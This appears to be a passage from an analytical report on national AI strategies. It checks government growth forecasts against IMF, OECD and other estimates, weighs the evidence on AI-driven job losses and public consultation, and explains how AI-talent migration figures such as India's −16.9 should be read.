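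The UK government's press release *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) attributes to the IMF an estimate that AI, if "fully embraced", can raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. It adds that the gains could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy* repeated both figures.

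The government's 1.5 percent figure comes from the IMF's World Economic Outlook of April 2024. Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024) reports that the IMF's range for Britain was 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year, but the government cited only the upper end. Scaled down in proportion, £47 billion becomes about £28 billion at the lower end. Readers could tell from the words "as much as" that 1.5 percent was a maximum, but not how far below it the minimum lay.

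The £47 billion appears to be the average amount that AI would add to Britain's annual GDP each year, on top of the gains from earlier years. GDP is roughly £2.9 trillion, and 1.5 percent of that is about £43 billion, rising as the economy grows. After ten years the economy would be some £470 billion a year larger, or about 16 percent, which matches the IMF's upper estimate for the size of the effect. The figure is easy to misread as a steady £47 billion a year, which would be a much smaller promise than the government made.

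In a July 2024 statement to the UK Parliament, six months before the press release, the science minister gave the same 1.5 percent figure and said that the impact depended on how widely firms adopted AI and that "realisation could be gradual". The press release included the condition about adoption but not the warning about speed.

IMF staff have since produced a much lower estimate. Bellon and colleagues report a 2025 figure of 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year for Britain in the medium term, and the top of that range is below the bottom of the old one. Part of the drop comes from a narrower definition. The new figure covers only total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it leaves out gains from extra investment in machines.

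The same paper has the best available answer to the fifth question. Bellon and colleagues built a model in which firms decide whether to adopt AI, fitted it to the British economy, and then changed the policies in the model. Halving the regulatory constraints on AI and expanding the supply of AI skills together raised the output gain by two thirds over the baseline, so about three fifths of the larger gain would have come without the reforms. They also found that a domestic AI industry has value as insurance, which a growth figure leaves out, because losing access to foreign models could cause large losses of output.

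According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. The plan cites *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report that Public First produced for Google, which sells AI to British companies. The plan gives no range, adoption rate or deduction for losses.

He also does not make clear whether the £400 billion is the extra output in 2030 alone or the cumulative total up to then. If it is the output of a single year, AI has to make the economy about 14 percent larger in six years, or 2.2 percent a year, which would transform the economy. If it is cumulative, an extra 0.7 percent a year is enough. The consultancy BCG, which states that its totals are cumulative, equates £400 billion over a decade with only 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year, an effect that statisticians would struggle to detect.

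### India's 1.3 points

India's 2018 strategy, by the government think tank NITI Aayog, similarly claims that AI will raise the country's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. The figure comes from the consultancy Accenture, which sells AI services. Its economists compared a baseline with a future in which the economy had fully absorbed AI, so they assumed successful adoption instead of predicting it. They also made the estimate before the strategy existed, so it cannot measure what the strategy would achieve.

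The wording can again be read in two ways. If growth is 1.3 points higher in every year from 2018 to 2035, the economy ends up nearly a quarter larger than it otherwise would be. If the boost rises steadily to 1.3 points in 2035, the gain is about half that.

India's low wages also give reason to doubt Accenture's figure. Bellon and colleagues point out that AI saves more money where wages are high, because it does work that would otherwise need expensive staff. Indian wages are far below British ones, yet the Indian figure is close to the top of the IMF's old range for Britain. AI could help India in other ways, such as by making up for a shortage of doctors or teachers, but Accenture's figure would need an argument of that sort to support it.

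### What independent estimates assume

Estimates of what AI will add to productivity in advanced economies over a decade run from below 1 percent to 35 percent, according to Bellon and colleagues. To get these figures, most economists estimate the share of tasks that AI can do, multiply it by the share of those tasks for which firms will actually use AI, then multiply by the average saving per task. The studies that Bellon and colleagues review put the share of tasks AI can do at 23 to 80 percent and the productivity gain on a task at 15 to 55 percent.

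The best-known low estimate of AI's productivity gains comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He took about 20 percent of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages, as exposed to AI. He assumed that firms would find AI profitable for 23 percent of these within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of 14.4 percent gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over the decade. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the remaining tasks would be harder for AI to learn.

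Other inputs give very different answers. If firms could profitably use AI for half of all tasks and saved 25 percent on each, the same multiplication would yield 12.5 percent, which is inside the range the British government took from the IMF. Forecasters disagree mostly about what AI can do and how soon firms will use it.

More recent estimates lie between these extremes. In a 2025 study of the G7 countries, economists at the OECD estimated that AI would raise labour productivity growth in Britain and the United States by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. BCG's three scenarios for Britain range from 0.3 to 0.8 points. The ten-year figures below compound the yearly ones.

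| Estimate | Per year | Over ten years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024, United States | under 0.1% | 0.66% | AI profitable for 4.6% of tasks |
| Reported by Bellon and colleagues, Britain | 0.1–0.5% | 1–5% | Medium term; excludes added capital |
| BCG, Britain | 0.3–0.8% | 3–8% | AI gets no better than it is now |
| OECD, 2025, Britain and United States | 0.4–1.3% | 4–14% | AI's abilities expand |
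| IMF, April 2024, Britain | 0.9–1.5% | 9–16% | Firms embrace AI fully at the top end |

Some rows measure total factor productivity and others labour productivity, which usually rises more, so small differences between them mean little.

The low estimates are most outdated in their assumptions about AI. Acemoglu's list of exposed tasks came from judgements made in 2023 about the language models of that time, and his estimated savings came from early experiments with writing assistants and customer-service tools. Systems available in 2026 can carry out long software tasks with little supervision. He also left out scientific discoveries by AI because he expected them to matter little within ten years, but AI has since begun to do original research. His 0.66 percent is best read as an estimate for the AI of 2023. BCG's scenarios have the same weakness because, by design, they assume that AI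 stops improving. Bellon and colleagues say that current estimates in general may be too low if AI speeds up innovation.

None of this justifies McKinsey's 22 percent figure. Better AI raises what firms could gain, but output rises only once they reorganise their work around it. Bellon and colleagues found that skills explained more of the difference in adoption between countries than digital infrastructure or openness to trade did. They also list obstacles in Britain, including slow construction of data centres and power supply, uncertain regulation and a shortage of finance for growing firms. A country whose AI specialists leave may therefore end up near the bottom of any of these ranges, however good the models become.

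### Whether an ambitious figure can help to bring about the growth

An exaggerated growth forecast may still do some good by encouraging investment. A company deciding whether to build a data centre in Wales has to guess whether British firms will rent the computing power. Those firms have to guess whether the computing power will be available when they decide whether to retrain their staff. If both believe the government's forecast, both invest, and their investment produces part of the predicted growth. A cautious range such as 0.1 to 0.5 percent might leave each waiting for the other.

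The investment announced alongside Britain's 2025 plan is weak evidence that a growth figure attracts investment. On the day of the launch, the government said that Vantage Data Centres, Nscale and Kyndryl had committed £14 billion and 13,250 jobs. Companies do not plan investments on that scale in a day, so they can hardly have been reacting to a number in the same press release. Another £25 billion of data centre investment had been announced in the previous six months. Promises of faster planning permission and connections to the electricity grid are a simpler explanation, and the government could have made them without any growth figure.

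Better evidence would come from board papers or interviews with investors, which might show that a company changed its plans because a forecast led it to expect more demand. Researchers could also compare governments that published a large figure with others that offered similar money and planning rules but no figure, though they would have to count only what companies actually built. Nscale's promise of a data centre in Loughton by 2026 is already due for such a check, and Kyndryl's promise of up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool will be due in early 2028.

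Large investors also make their own forecasts, so a headline number may have more influence inside government than with them. The AI Council put its 10 percent figure in the first paragraph of its case for a national strategy, and the strategy appeared eight months later. The officials who read the figure would have to say whether it influenced them.

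## Checking what a strategy says about lost jobs

The growth forecasts quoted in national AI strategies rest partly on AI doing work that people are now paid to do. A government that counts the extra output should therefore also account for the people who did the work. Governments estimate the gains far more readily than the losses, and when officials do discuss losses, they often quote a figure that measures something else.

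### Exposure, displacement and net employment

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or change. Labour displacement is the loss of jobs or tasks to AI. Net employment is the number of people with jobs after counting jobs gained and lost. The European Training Foundation (2026), an EU agency, reviewed the literature and found that early studies focused on displacement, while later, more refined ones treat changes in the content of jobs as the most common effect.

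Suppose a country's insurers employ 10,000 claims handlers, and AI could do 60 percent of their work, a share known as exposure. A newspaper might report that 6,000 jobs are at risk. But the insurers use AI for only half of what it could do, because the rest involves distressed customers or old computer systems. AI then does 30 percent of the work, which would replace 3,000 handlers if the number of claims stayed the same. However, cheaper claims handling lets the insurers cut prices and sell 20 percent more policies, so claims also rise by 20 percent. The work left for people is 10,000 × 1.2 × 0.7, or 8,400 jobs, so 1,600 jobs disappear. If the insurers also hire 500 people to run and check the AI systems, net employment falls by 1,100.

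Someone could quote 6,000, 3,000, 1,600 or 1,100 for the same industry, or mention only the 500 new jobs. The insurers could also cut the 1,600 jobs without dismissing anyone. If a tenth of the handlers leave every year anyway, the insurers can shrink to 8,400 in under two years by not replacing them, but young people looking for a first job would then find no openings.

*Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, by Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, lists three factors that decide how far exposure turns into displacement, none of which an exposure figure includes. First, automating one task can make a worker's other tasks more valuable. Second, cheaper output can bring in more customers, and in the example the handlers would keep all their posts if sales rose by 43 percent. Third, workers with fewer kinds of task are easier to replace, so a warehouse worker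 with a few core tasks is more at risk than a consultant who also has to manage clients and exercise judgement.

### Five questions about lost jobs

1. Which workers does the government expect to lose work? A useful answer specifies occupations, and preferably age, sex and region as well.
2. Is there a number, and does it measure exposure, displacement or net employment? A range is good enough.
3. Do the losses stand beside the gains, for the same years and from the same kind of calculation?
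4. Has the government set aside money for the people affected? A new master's degree in AI is of little use to a dismissed clerk.
5. Who will measure what happens, and when will they publish it?

### The checklist applied

The UK government's AI plan of January 2025 deals with lost jobs in one of its 50 recommendations. Its author, Matt Clifford, was certain that AI would replace some jobs, augment many and create "an unknown number". He advised the government to make sure workers could retrain, and mentioned Singapore's online platform for AI skills as a model. He did not specify which workers, how many, or a budget. He did ask the government to measure the shortage of AI specialists.

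A year later, the UK government went much further in its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), a review of evidence rather than a strategy. Using IMF estimates, it put about 70 percent of British workers in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, compared with about 60 percent in the United States. It put about 35 percent of all British workers in jobs where AI is more likely to help them, because society may not accept a machine working unsupervised, and 32 percent in jobs where AI is more likely to take over tasks. It warned that nobody has tested such indices of exposure to AI much against real outcomes. It reported falls in hiring but gave no forecast of job losses.

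Canada's 2026 strategy is the clearest case of estimating job gains but not losses. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists "up to" 250,000 new jobs by 2031 among its outcomes, but later projects "over" 250,000 new "AI-relevant" jobs. The same number is therefore a maximum in one passage and a minimum in another, and an AI-relevant job may be an old job with new software. According to HCAMag's *Federal government releases national AI strategy putting workforce transformation at the centre*, Evan Solomon, the minister responsible, acknowledged that officials had used OECD modelling to estimate the gains but not displacement, which he called too difficult to predict.

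About 21 million people work in Canada. Some 31 percent of them, or about 6.5 million, are in jobs where AI tends to compete with workers, according to Statistics Canada's classification as reported in HCAMag's *Ottawa won't say how many jobs AI will destroy*. If AI eliminated about one in 26 of those jobs by 2031, the losses would cancel out all 250,000 of the new ones. The strategy gives no information that would help a reader judge whether losses are likely to be higher or lower than that.

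The Canadian government does better at identifying which workers are at risk. It describes sectors where most workers are women as the "most exposed to early disruption", though it doesn't list them in that passage. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, also reported in 2026 that women's jobs are more exposed than men's. But the government's remedy is to speed up the use of AI in those sectors. This may help women who keep their jobs and learn the new tools, but it could also cause other women to lose their jobs sooner.

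The UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* gives a headline gain of AED 335 billion, or 26 percent more output. Officials calculated it by assuming that every industry automates as much as it can, which also implies the most displacement. The full gain arrives only if customers buy the extra output or displaced workers find something else to produce. The officials argue that in some sectors most of the benefit will come from better performance. In oil and gas, they attribute 85 percent to better performance and 15 percent to replacing labour. They also plan career advice and training for workers at risk of automation, according to a summary by ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, also titled *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. Most workers in the Emirates are foreigners whose right to stay usually depends on a job,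 so many of those displaced would probably leave the country and never appear in its unemployment figures.

| Document | Workers at risk | Losses beside gains | Support | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK plan, 2025 | None specified | "Some jobs", beside a £400 billion gain | Retraining, no sum | None for lost jobs |
| UK evidence review, 2026 | 32% of workers, in jobs where AI may take over tasks | Past falls in hiring, no forecast | Outside its scope | New government unit |
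| Canada, 2026 | Sectors where most workers are women | No losses, beside 250,000 new jobs | Training, job matching, 90,000 youth placements | Statistics Canada, $25 million over six years |
| UAE, for 2031 | "Workers at risk of job automation" | AED 335 billion gain, assuming full automation | Career advice and training | AI council oversees the whole strategy |

The British review treats job loss most seriously, but it was written by officials who had no growth target to promote in it. Among the strategies, Canada's has the most money behind its measures, but $50 million of that goes to a job-matching website, which helps only if there are jobs available. HCAMag points out that the strategy promises employer-led training for mid-career workers but neither requires employers to provide it nor funds it directly.

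For poorer countries, a reader also has to check what a strategy says about jobs that are never created. Adebanjo (2026), in *Tackling the AI Challenge to Employment*, an opinion piece in the Nigerian newspaper ThisDay, argues that worries about lawyers and accountants concern only the country's small formal-sector elite. He sees a greater risk to repetitive manufacturing, basic data processing, call centres and routine clerical work, which absorbed workers when other countries industrialised. His case is stronger for call centres and clerical work than for factories, where the main threat is from robots, which still cost a lot compared with Nigerian wages. Employment surveys can't record jobs that were never created, so a government would have to look at investment plans instead.

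Few studies have systematically counted how often strategies mention job loss. Dutton's low ranking of the future of work covers a whole policy area, not job loss alone. *AI Integration and Economic Divides* (Gualandri and Kuzior, 2024) counts risk-related terms in the strategies of India, Bangladesh, Germany, the UAE, Egypt and the United States, and compares the counts with each country's income and the size of its manufacturing sector. Six countries are too few to establish a pattern, and a word count doesn't distinguish a warning about unemployment from a reassurance that there will be none.

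### Whether missing voices explain the missing losses

One possible explanation is that the people most likely to lose their jobs took no part in writing the strategies. In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) examined whom governments consulted in 68 countries and the European Union. They chose the sample for a mix of regions and incomes, so it does not represent the whole world. For each country with a consultation, they answered 14 questions, such as whether officials supplied background documents or asked for comments before the final version. They relied mostly on public information online and wrote to the agencies involved to fill gaps.

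By October 2022, 43 of the 69 had a strategy. Only 18 had tried to involve citizens, and 13 of these had let anyone comment. Aaronson and Zable credit the governments of Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay with showing that comments had influenced the text. Germany's inclusion is doubtful, because its government consulted only organisations and never explained how it had used their comments. Chile had the most thorough process, with webinars, regional round tables and a published report on what had changed. India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments only after publishing their strategies.

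Few people responded to the consultations. Norway received 51 responses, Germany 88 and Britain 413, and the average consultation lasted about a month. Companies made up 52 percent of the German respondents and professional organisations another 27 percent. Only 14 percent of Ireland's commenters were members of the public, and under 4 percent of Norway's were individuals without an affiliation. None of the breakdowns has a separate category for trade unions, so a reader cannot tell how many took part.

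Nigeria's more recent strategy follows the same pattern. The contributor list in the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from the government's information technology agency, NITDA, has 151 entries. Seven are from Huawei, five each from Meta and Microsoft, three from Amazon and two from Google. The ministries of health, education and communications appear, but the labour ministry and trade unions do not. The drafters did have job forecasts, since their references include the World Economic Forum's 2023 jobs report. In that report, large employers expected 83 million jobs to disappear and 69 million to be created by 2027 from all causes, not only AI.

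Leaving groups out of consultations does not seem to be the main reason that strategies omit job losses. Labour organisations took part in Canada's large consultation, yet its strategy gives no figure for losses. The Canadian Union of Public Employees, which had wanted compulsory retraining, complained that the strategy "soft-pedals protections against the risks of AI". *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026) reports that the British government announced a unit on AI and jobs in January 2026, with the head of the Prospect trade union on its advisory panel. Officials published their evidence review the same day, so although the review was frank, the panel can hardly have shaped it.

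Two countries are too few to settle the question, and Aaronson and Zable did not record what governments wrote about jobs in their strategies. Somebody could check all 43 strategies for mentions of job losses and compare the 18 countries that consulted citizens with the 25 that did not. Any difference might still be due to something other than consultation, such as stronger unions or freer newspapers.

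Parliamentary debates suggest a different explanation. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used a language model to classify speeches on AI and work among 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the remedies that speakers mentioned, support for adoption and investment made up 55.2 percent, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation, such as unemployment insurance or shorter working hours, 2.3 percent. Speakers may have proposed compensation so rarely partly because existing benefits already cover displaced workers.

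Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government were more likely to present AI as an opportunity and favour its adoption, while opposition parties tended to present it as a threat and favour regulation. The difference remained after they controlled for party family, country and year, so left-right ideology alone does not explain it. Governments write the strategies, and the same party might well describe AI differently after losing an election. Wider consultation would not remove a government's incentive to present AI favourably.

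### What the employment data show

The clearest signs of displacement are among young people in jobs that AI can largely do. US employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent from its 2024 level. The British review cites a 2025 study of American payroll data by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of early-career workers fell by 13 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI and stayed stable or grew in less exposed ones. In Britain, the number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming fell by 44 percent in 2024.

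Job advertisements have followed a similar pattern. Klein Teeselink, at King's College London, found that British occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI (clearly but not extremely above average) had 3.9 percent fewer postings. The effect became statistically significant about seven months after ChatGPT's release and appeared only in well-paid jobs. But postings returned to their original level after about 20 months, which suggests a pause in hiring more than a permanent loss. McKinsey found that British advertisements fell 38 percent for highly exposed jobs between 2022 and 2025, and 21 percent for the least exposed. Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would explain less than half of the fall for highly exposed jobs.

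Both analyses measure what AI could do, not whether firms used it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, two Harvard researchers whose work HCAMag reports, compared American firms that had and had not adopted generative AI, using résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers. Six quarters after adoption, junior employment was roughly 9 percent lower at the adopting firms than at the others, while senior employment kept rising. The adopting firms had mostly stopped hiring juniors instead of dismissing them, as the insurers did in the example above. This is better evidence than a comparison of occupations, but firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest. Many are technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic and might have cut back anyway.

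Other researchers find little or no effect of AI on jobs. The Yale Budget Lab examined 33 months of American data and found that the mix of occupations was changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions, and that the share of workers in occupations exposed to AI was stable. Its researchers attribute much of the fall in hiring to interest rates, which began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The increases most affected information, finance and professional services, the sectors most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard, using detailed Danish records, found no measurable effect of AI on workers' earnings or hours, even among daily users, and no change in the number of jobs that adopting workplaces created or cut. Statistics Canada has not seen exposed occupations decline faster than others.

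A study can find no effect on jobs without ruling out a sizeable one. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) estimates the link between exposure to AI and employment growth across 686 American occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. The estimate is −0.007, with a margin of error from −0.022 to 0.008, so the data fit a small loss, no change or a small gain. By the paper's calculation, even the Danish results are compatible with job losses equal to about a third of the working time that AI saved.

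Low adoption also helps to explain why national statistics show so little effect on jobs. The British review reports that about one firm in five uses AI or plans to, and that under a third of employees in adopting firms use it. If all firms were the same size, fewer than 7 percent of employees would be using AI at work, and large effects on them could easily disappear in a national average. The review also notes that people use AI agents, which carry out a task on their own, to automate work more often than they use chatbots that way, but most of the employment studies cover the years when people mainly used chatbots.

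The evidence shows a plausible problem for people entering exposed professions, and it is large enough that a government's strategy should mention it. The problem could also push young specialists to look for work abroad. A strategy doesn't have to predict mass unemployment, because the evidence doesn't show it. Canada's 90,000 placements for young people at least address the right group, though nobody knows how many will lead to lasting jobs.

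### How governments answer the criticism

Ministers usually reply that the effects are too uncertain to forecast. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the scale of change was uncertain and that the government was planning for a range of plausible outcomes, according to the parliamentary answers reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Minouche Shafik, who advises the government on the economy, said that some of the loudest warnings come from people selling AI, according to HRreview's *Labour market yet to show major AI impact on jobs*. She also said that AI's effect was not yet visible in the labour statistics, which was a fair summary of most national data.

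Because job losses from AI are uncertain, governments have good reason to publish a range of estimates, as they do for the gains, which are no easier to predict. Britain's ministers apparently already have several scenarios for jobs. Yet the employment minister, Diana Johnson, said in a written answer that her department had made no current assessment of AI's potential impact on employment, according to the news site PoliticsHome. PoliticsHome guesses that officials have tried to model the losses but do not want to alarm voters. Her answer is equally consistent with nobody having tried.

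Governments also point to the training chapters of their strategies. Britain aims to improve the skills of 10 million workers by 2030 and, with companies, has delivered more than a million AI courses, according to the UK government's progress report. The number of courses measures how much training took place, not whether people who lost jobs found new ones. Training is also a weak remedy for people who have never been hired. It works best for the 35 percent of British workers whose jobs AI is likely to complement, although they need help least.

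The best defence of a strategy that says little about lost jobs is that other parts of government deal with unemployment and a strategy is not a labour forecast. The OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* partly supports this. It finds that the G7 countries, the EU and several Latin American governments handle most questions about AI and work through their existing labour policies, and that measures aimed specifically at AI are most developed for skills and adoption. For example, a clerk displaced by AI can claim the same unemployment benefit as one whose employer goes bankrupt.

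That defence holds only if the other work exists. Much can depend on this in Nigeria, where most people work informally, without unemployment insurance. The head of the country's social insurance fund has called for an overhaul of social protection because of AI, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: AI Disruption*. When officials say that another ministry is looking after displaced workers, a reader can ask for the title and date of its latest assessment, and ask which benefit a displaced worker could claim today.

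## Counting how many AI specialists arrive and leave

Nobody keeps a worldwide register of AI specialists, so researchers use conference papers, patents and online career profiles to estimate how many enter and leave a country. Estimates for the same country can differ in size, and even in whether they show a net gain or a net loss, mostly because researchers count different people or measure different things.

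### Stock, flow, rate and retention

- **Stock** is the number of specialists working in a country on a given date.
- **Gross flows** are the arrivals and the departures over a period, each counted separately.
- **Net flow** = arrivals − departures.
- **Net rate** = net flow ÷ base × 10,000, or × 100 for a percentage. The base may be the country's specialists, its inhabitants or its members on a website.
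- **Retention rate** = specialists educated in the country who work there ÷ all specialists educated in the country.

Migration is only one of the things that change a stock:

stock at the end = stock at the start + arrivals − departures + new entrants − people leaving the field + relabelled profiles

The last item covers people who were already doing much the same work but now describe it as AI.

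Suppose a country has 10,000 AI specialists. In one year, 500 arrive and 700 leave, 1,200 graduate or retrain into the field, 300 retire or change occupation, and 800 programmers add AI skills to their online profiles. The number of specialists rises by 15 percent, to 11,500, although the net flow is −200. Both figures are accurate, but politicians could use them to support opposite claims. The net flow is −2 percent of the specialists at the start of the year, or −0.4 per 10,000 of the country's 5 million LinkedIn members.

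Suppose also that 12,000 of the world's specialists studied in this country and 9,000 of them work there, a retention rate of 75 percent. The country employs 11,500 specialists, so over their careers it has lost 500 more than it has gained. This career balance doesn't show whether the losses happened last year or twenty years ago.

Reports often give a percentage without its base, but a rough calculation can rule out a wrong guess about what the base is. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni 2026), a brief for the Berlin think tank interface, reports that the share of US workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3 percent in 2021 to nearly 6 percent by 2025. If the base were all US workers, some 9 million people would have left. The base must be a much smaller group, probably people who changed jobs.

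### Whom the four datasets count

The narrowest dataset covers authors at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published it in September 2026 in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and the researchers used AI tools to process data on more than 10,000 of them. They used the method of MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, so readers can compare the results with those for 2022, although the earlier sample was much smaller. The sample leaves out engineers who do not publish and scientists whose employers keep their work secret.

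Stanford HAI uses a wider count of "top AI authors and inventors" by Zeki, a company that sells data on skilled workers. Zeki has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models, and tracks them through public career histories from 2010 to 2025. It uses "top" loosely, since fewer than a fifth of those in India have a doctorate, compared with half of those in Britain. The published counts for the 21 countries covered add up to about 523,000. The remaining fifth of the people Zeki has identified presumably live elsewhere or have no clear location.

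The figures Stanford HAI takes from LinkedIn cover a broader workforce. LinkedIn counts a member as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have ever held an AI job. When such a member changes the location on their profile from Paris to London, LinkedIn records a departure from France and an arrival in Britain. It then divides each country's net flow by all its LinkedIn members, so the result also depends on how many people outside AI use LinkedIn there.

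Pal and colleagues identified 1.6 million AI professionals among 616 million people, using profiles collected by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. A language model sorted these professionals into three tiers: people who know about AI but work in non-technical or related jobs, software and data professionals, and AI researchers and engineers. It agreed with human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles. The researchers compared snapshots from April 2024 and September 2025, so their brief mainly covers the number of AI professionals at each date and how the make-up of that group changed.

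| Source | People counted | How it infers origin | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | Sample of NeurIPS 2025 authors | Country of undergraduate degree | People who do not publish there |
| Stanford HAI, Zeki data | AI authors and inventors in 21 countries | Earlier location in career history | China, all of Africa |
| Stanford HAI, LinkedIn data | Members with AI skills or jobs in about 50 countries | Previous location on the profile | China, Africa except South Africa |
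| Pal and colleagues | 1.6 million people in 84 countries | Country of first university degree | Workers in China, most of Africa |

Inferring specialists' origin from their first degree works well only for countries with few foreign undergraduates. According to Pal and colleagues, foreigners make up under 0.5 percent of undergraduates in India and 4 percent in the United States, but 18 percent in Britain and up to 28 percent in Australia and New Zealand. A Malaysian with a first degree from Melbourne counts as Australian in both datasets that use this method, so if she goes home to work, Australia appears to have lost a specialist.

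The number of AI specialists depends greatly on how they are defined. Zeki counts 50,460 authors and inventors in all of India, while Pal and colleagues find more than 207,000 AI professionals in Bengaluru alone. On LinkedIn, 1.01 percent of the well over 100 million Indian members count as AI talent, which is more than a million people.

### Where elite researchers study and work

Of the researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's sample, 41 percent work in China, up from 27 percent in 2022, and 34 percent work in the United States, down from 46 percent. About 25 percent work in all other countries combined, down slightly from 27 percent.

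The study also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures appear to compare where researchers work with where they earned their undergraduate degrees, rather than count moves made that year. The United States employs 34 percent of the sample and gave 13 percent their undergraduate degrees, and the difference of 21 points is roughly 2,145 people in a sample of about 10,200. China employs 41 percent and educated 57 percent, and the difference of 16 points fits 1,729 after rounding. A researcher who graduated in China, moved to California in 2009 and published at NeurIPS in 2025 would therefore be part of the American gain. The year is that of the conference, and the moves may have happened at any time before it.

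Each researcher has one country of origin and one country of work, so gains and losses across the world must cancel out. In the same figures, the United States has a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729, so all other countries together have a net loss of about 416, or 4 percent of the sample. They educated roughly 30 percent of these researchers and employ about 25 percent. Their combined loss is much smaller than China's, but individual countries' balances differ widely.

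The retention rate is 89 percent in the United States, 77 percent in South Korea, 69 percent in China, where it has risen since 2022, and 60 percent in Europe. Europe's rate presumably counts a German who works in Zurich as retained, so the rate for Germany alone could be well below 60 percent. South Korea's rate is based on fewer people than China's. If the sample was random and included 300 authors who studied in South Korea, the margin of error would be about 4 points, which would still leave South Korea ahead of China.

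Retention rates also don't measure arrivals. The United States educated 13 percent of elite researchers as undergraduates and retained 89 percent of them, so home-educated researchers make up about 12 points of the 34 percent who work there. Roughly two thirds of the elite researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad. China has a lower retention rate, but nearly all the elite researchers who work there also studied there. A government could raise its retention rate to 100 percent by preventing emigration and still have a weak research sector.

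South Korea's KAIST, a science and technology university, rose twelve places to third among the institutions producing this talent. The National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University rose from 25th and 29th in 2022 to 13th and 16th. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top 30, and no Indian institution made the list in either year.

### What India's −16.9 means

Stanford HAI reports that India had the largest net outflow of any country in 2025, at −16.9, but gives no unit in that sentence. *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026), an article on the Indian news site ThePrint, repeats the figure without a unit. A reader could easily take it for a percentage, which would mean that India lost about 8,500 of its 50,460 authors and inventors in one year.

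The chart behind the figure implies a far smaller loss. Its axis is labeled as a 12-month rolling average, and India's value of −16.92 is −203 divided by 12. Canada's −7.08 is −85 divided by 12, and the American 26.00 is 312 divided by 12. All 21 values in the chart are whole numbers of twelfths, rounded to two decimal places. Only 12 of the 100 possible two-digit endings fit this pattern, so it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The values appear to be averages of twelve monthly counts of people. If so, India lost 203 people net over the year, or 0.4 percent of its stock of 50,460.

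The totals support reading the values as numbers of people rather than percentages. One country's gain is usually another's loss, so numbers of people should roughly cancel out. Gains in eight countries total 502 and losses in eleven total 498, with Italy and Japan at zero. Percentages from countries as different in size as India and Denmark would be unlikely to cancel out so closely.

Stanford HAI confirms in the appendix that Zeki smooths its mobility data with a 12-month moving average, but does not state the unit. Reading the figures as monthly counts is therefore an inference, though a strong one. The main alternative is that each of the twelve values in the average was already a total for a whole year, in which case India's annual loss would be only about 17 people.

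India's loss was much larger a few years ago. The chart gives no value for India in 2022, but its scale for India runs down to −350, compared with −40 for most other countries. If the lowest point was near −300 people a month, India was losing about 3,600 people a year, and the loss has since shrunk by more than 90 percent. The American net gain fell about as steeply, from a peak of 324.6 people a month in 2022 to 26.0, or from about 3,900 people a year to 312.

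Some of this decline may come from slow record-keeping. People often take months to update a profile after a move, and until they do, Zeki counts them in their last known country. Recent arrivals and departures are therefore both too low, which pulls the latest net flow towards zero. If a third of the people who moved in 2025 had not yet updated their profiles, India's true loss would be about 300, not 203. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) is a partial check, because it follows people with doctorates in all fields. It shows their international moves falling by 19 percent in a year, while Zeki's arrivals in the United States fell by 80 percent over a similar period. Moves have evidently slowed, but the latest Zeki figures probably overstate the slowdown.

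The report also contradicts itself on what the figure means. In the research chapter, India has the largest net outflow of any country. In the policy chapter, Stanford HAI uses data from the same company to describe India as moving from net exporter to "net absorber" of talent. The data show that India's loss has shrunk sharply but has not yet become a gain. On LinkedIn, India was also losing AI talent in 2025, at −1.28 per 10,000 members. Since 1.01 percent of members count as AI talent, that is about 1.3 percent of its specialists in a year, three times the rate in the Zeki data.

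### Net flows for other countries

The table applies the same conversion to selected countries. The LinkedIn column has two figures because Stanford HAI printed two charts with different values for 2025. One is a bar chart of the fifteen countries with the highest values, and the other is a line chart of each country over several years.

| Country | Stock, Zeki | Implied net flow, 2025 | Share of stock | LinkedIn, per 10,000 members (bar / line) |
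|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50,460 | −203 | −0.4% | not shown / −1.28 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 | −0.3% | 1.23 / 0.07 |
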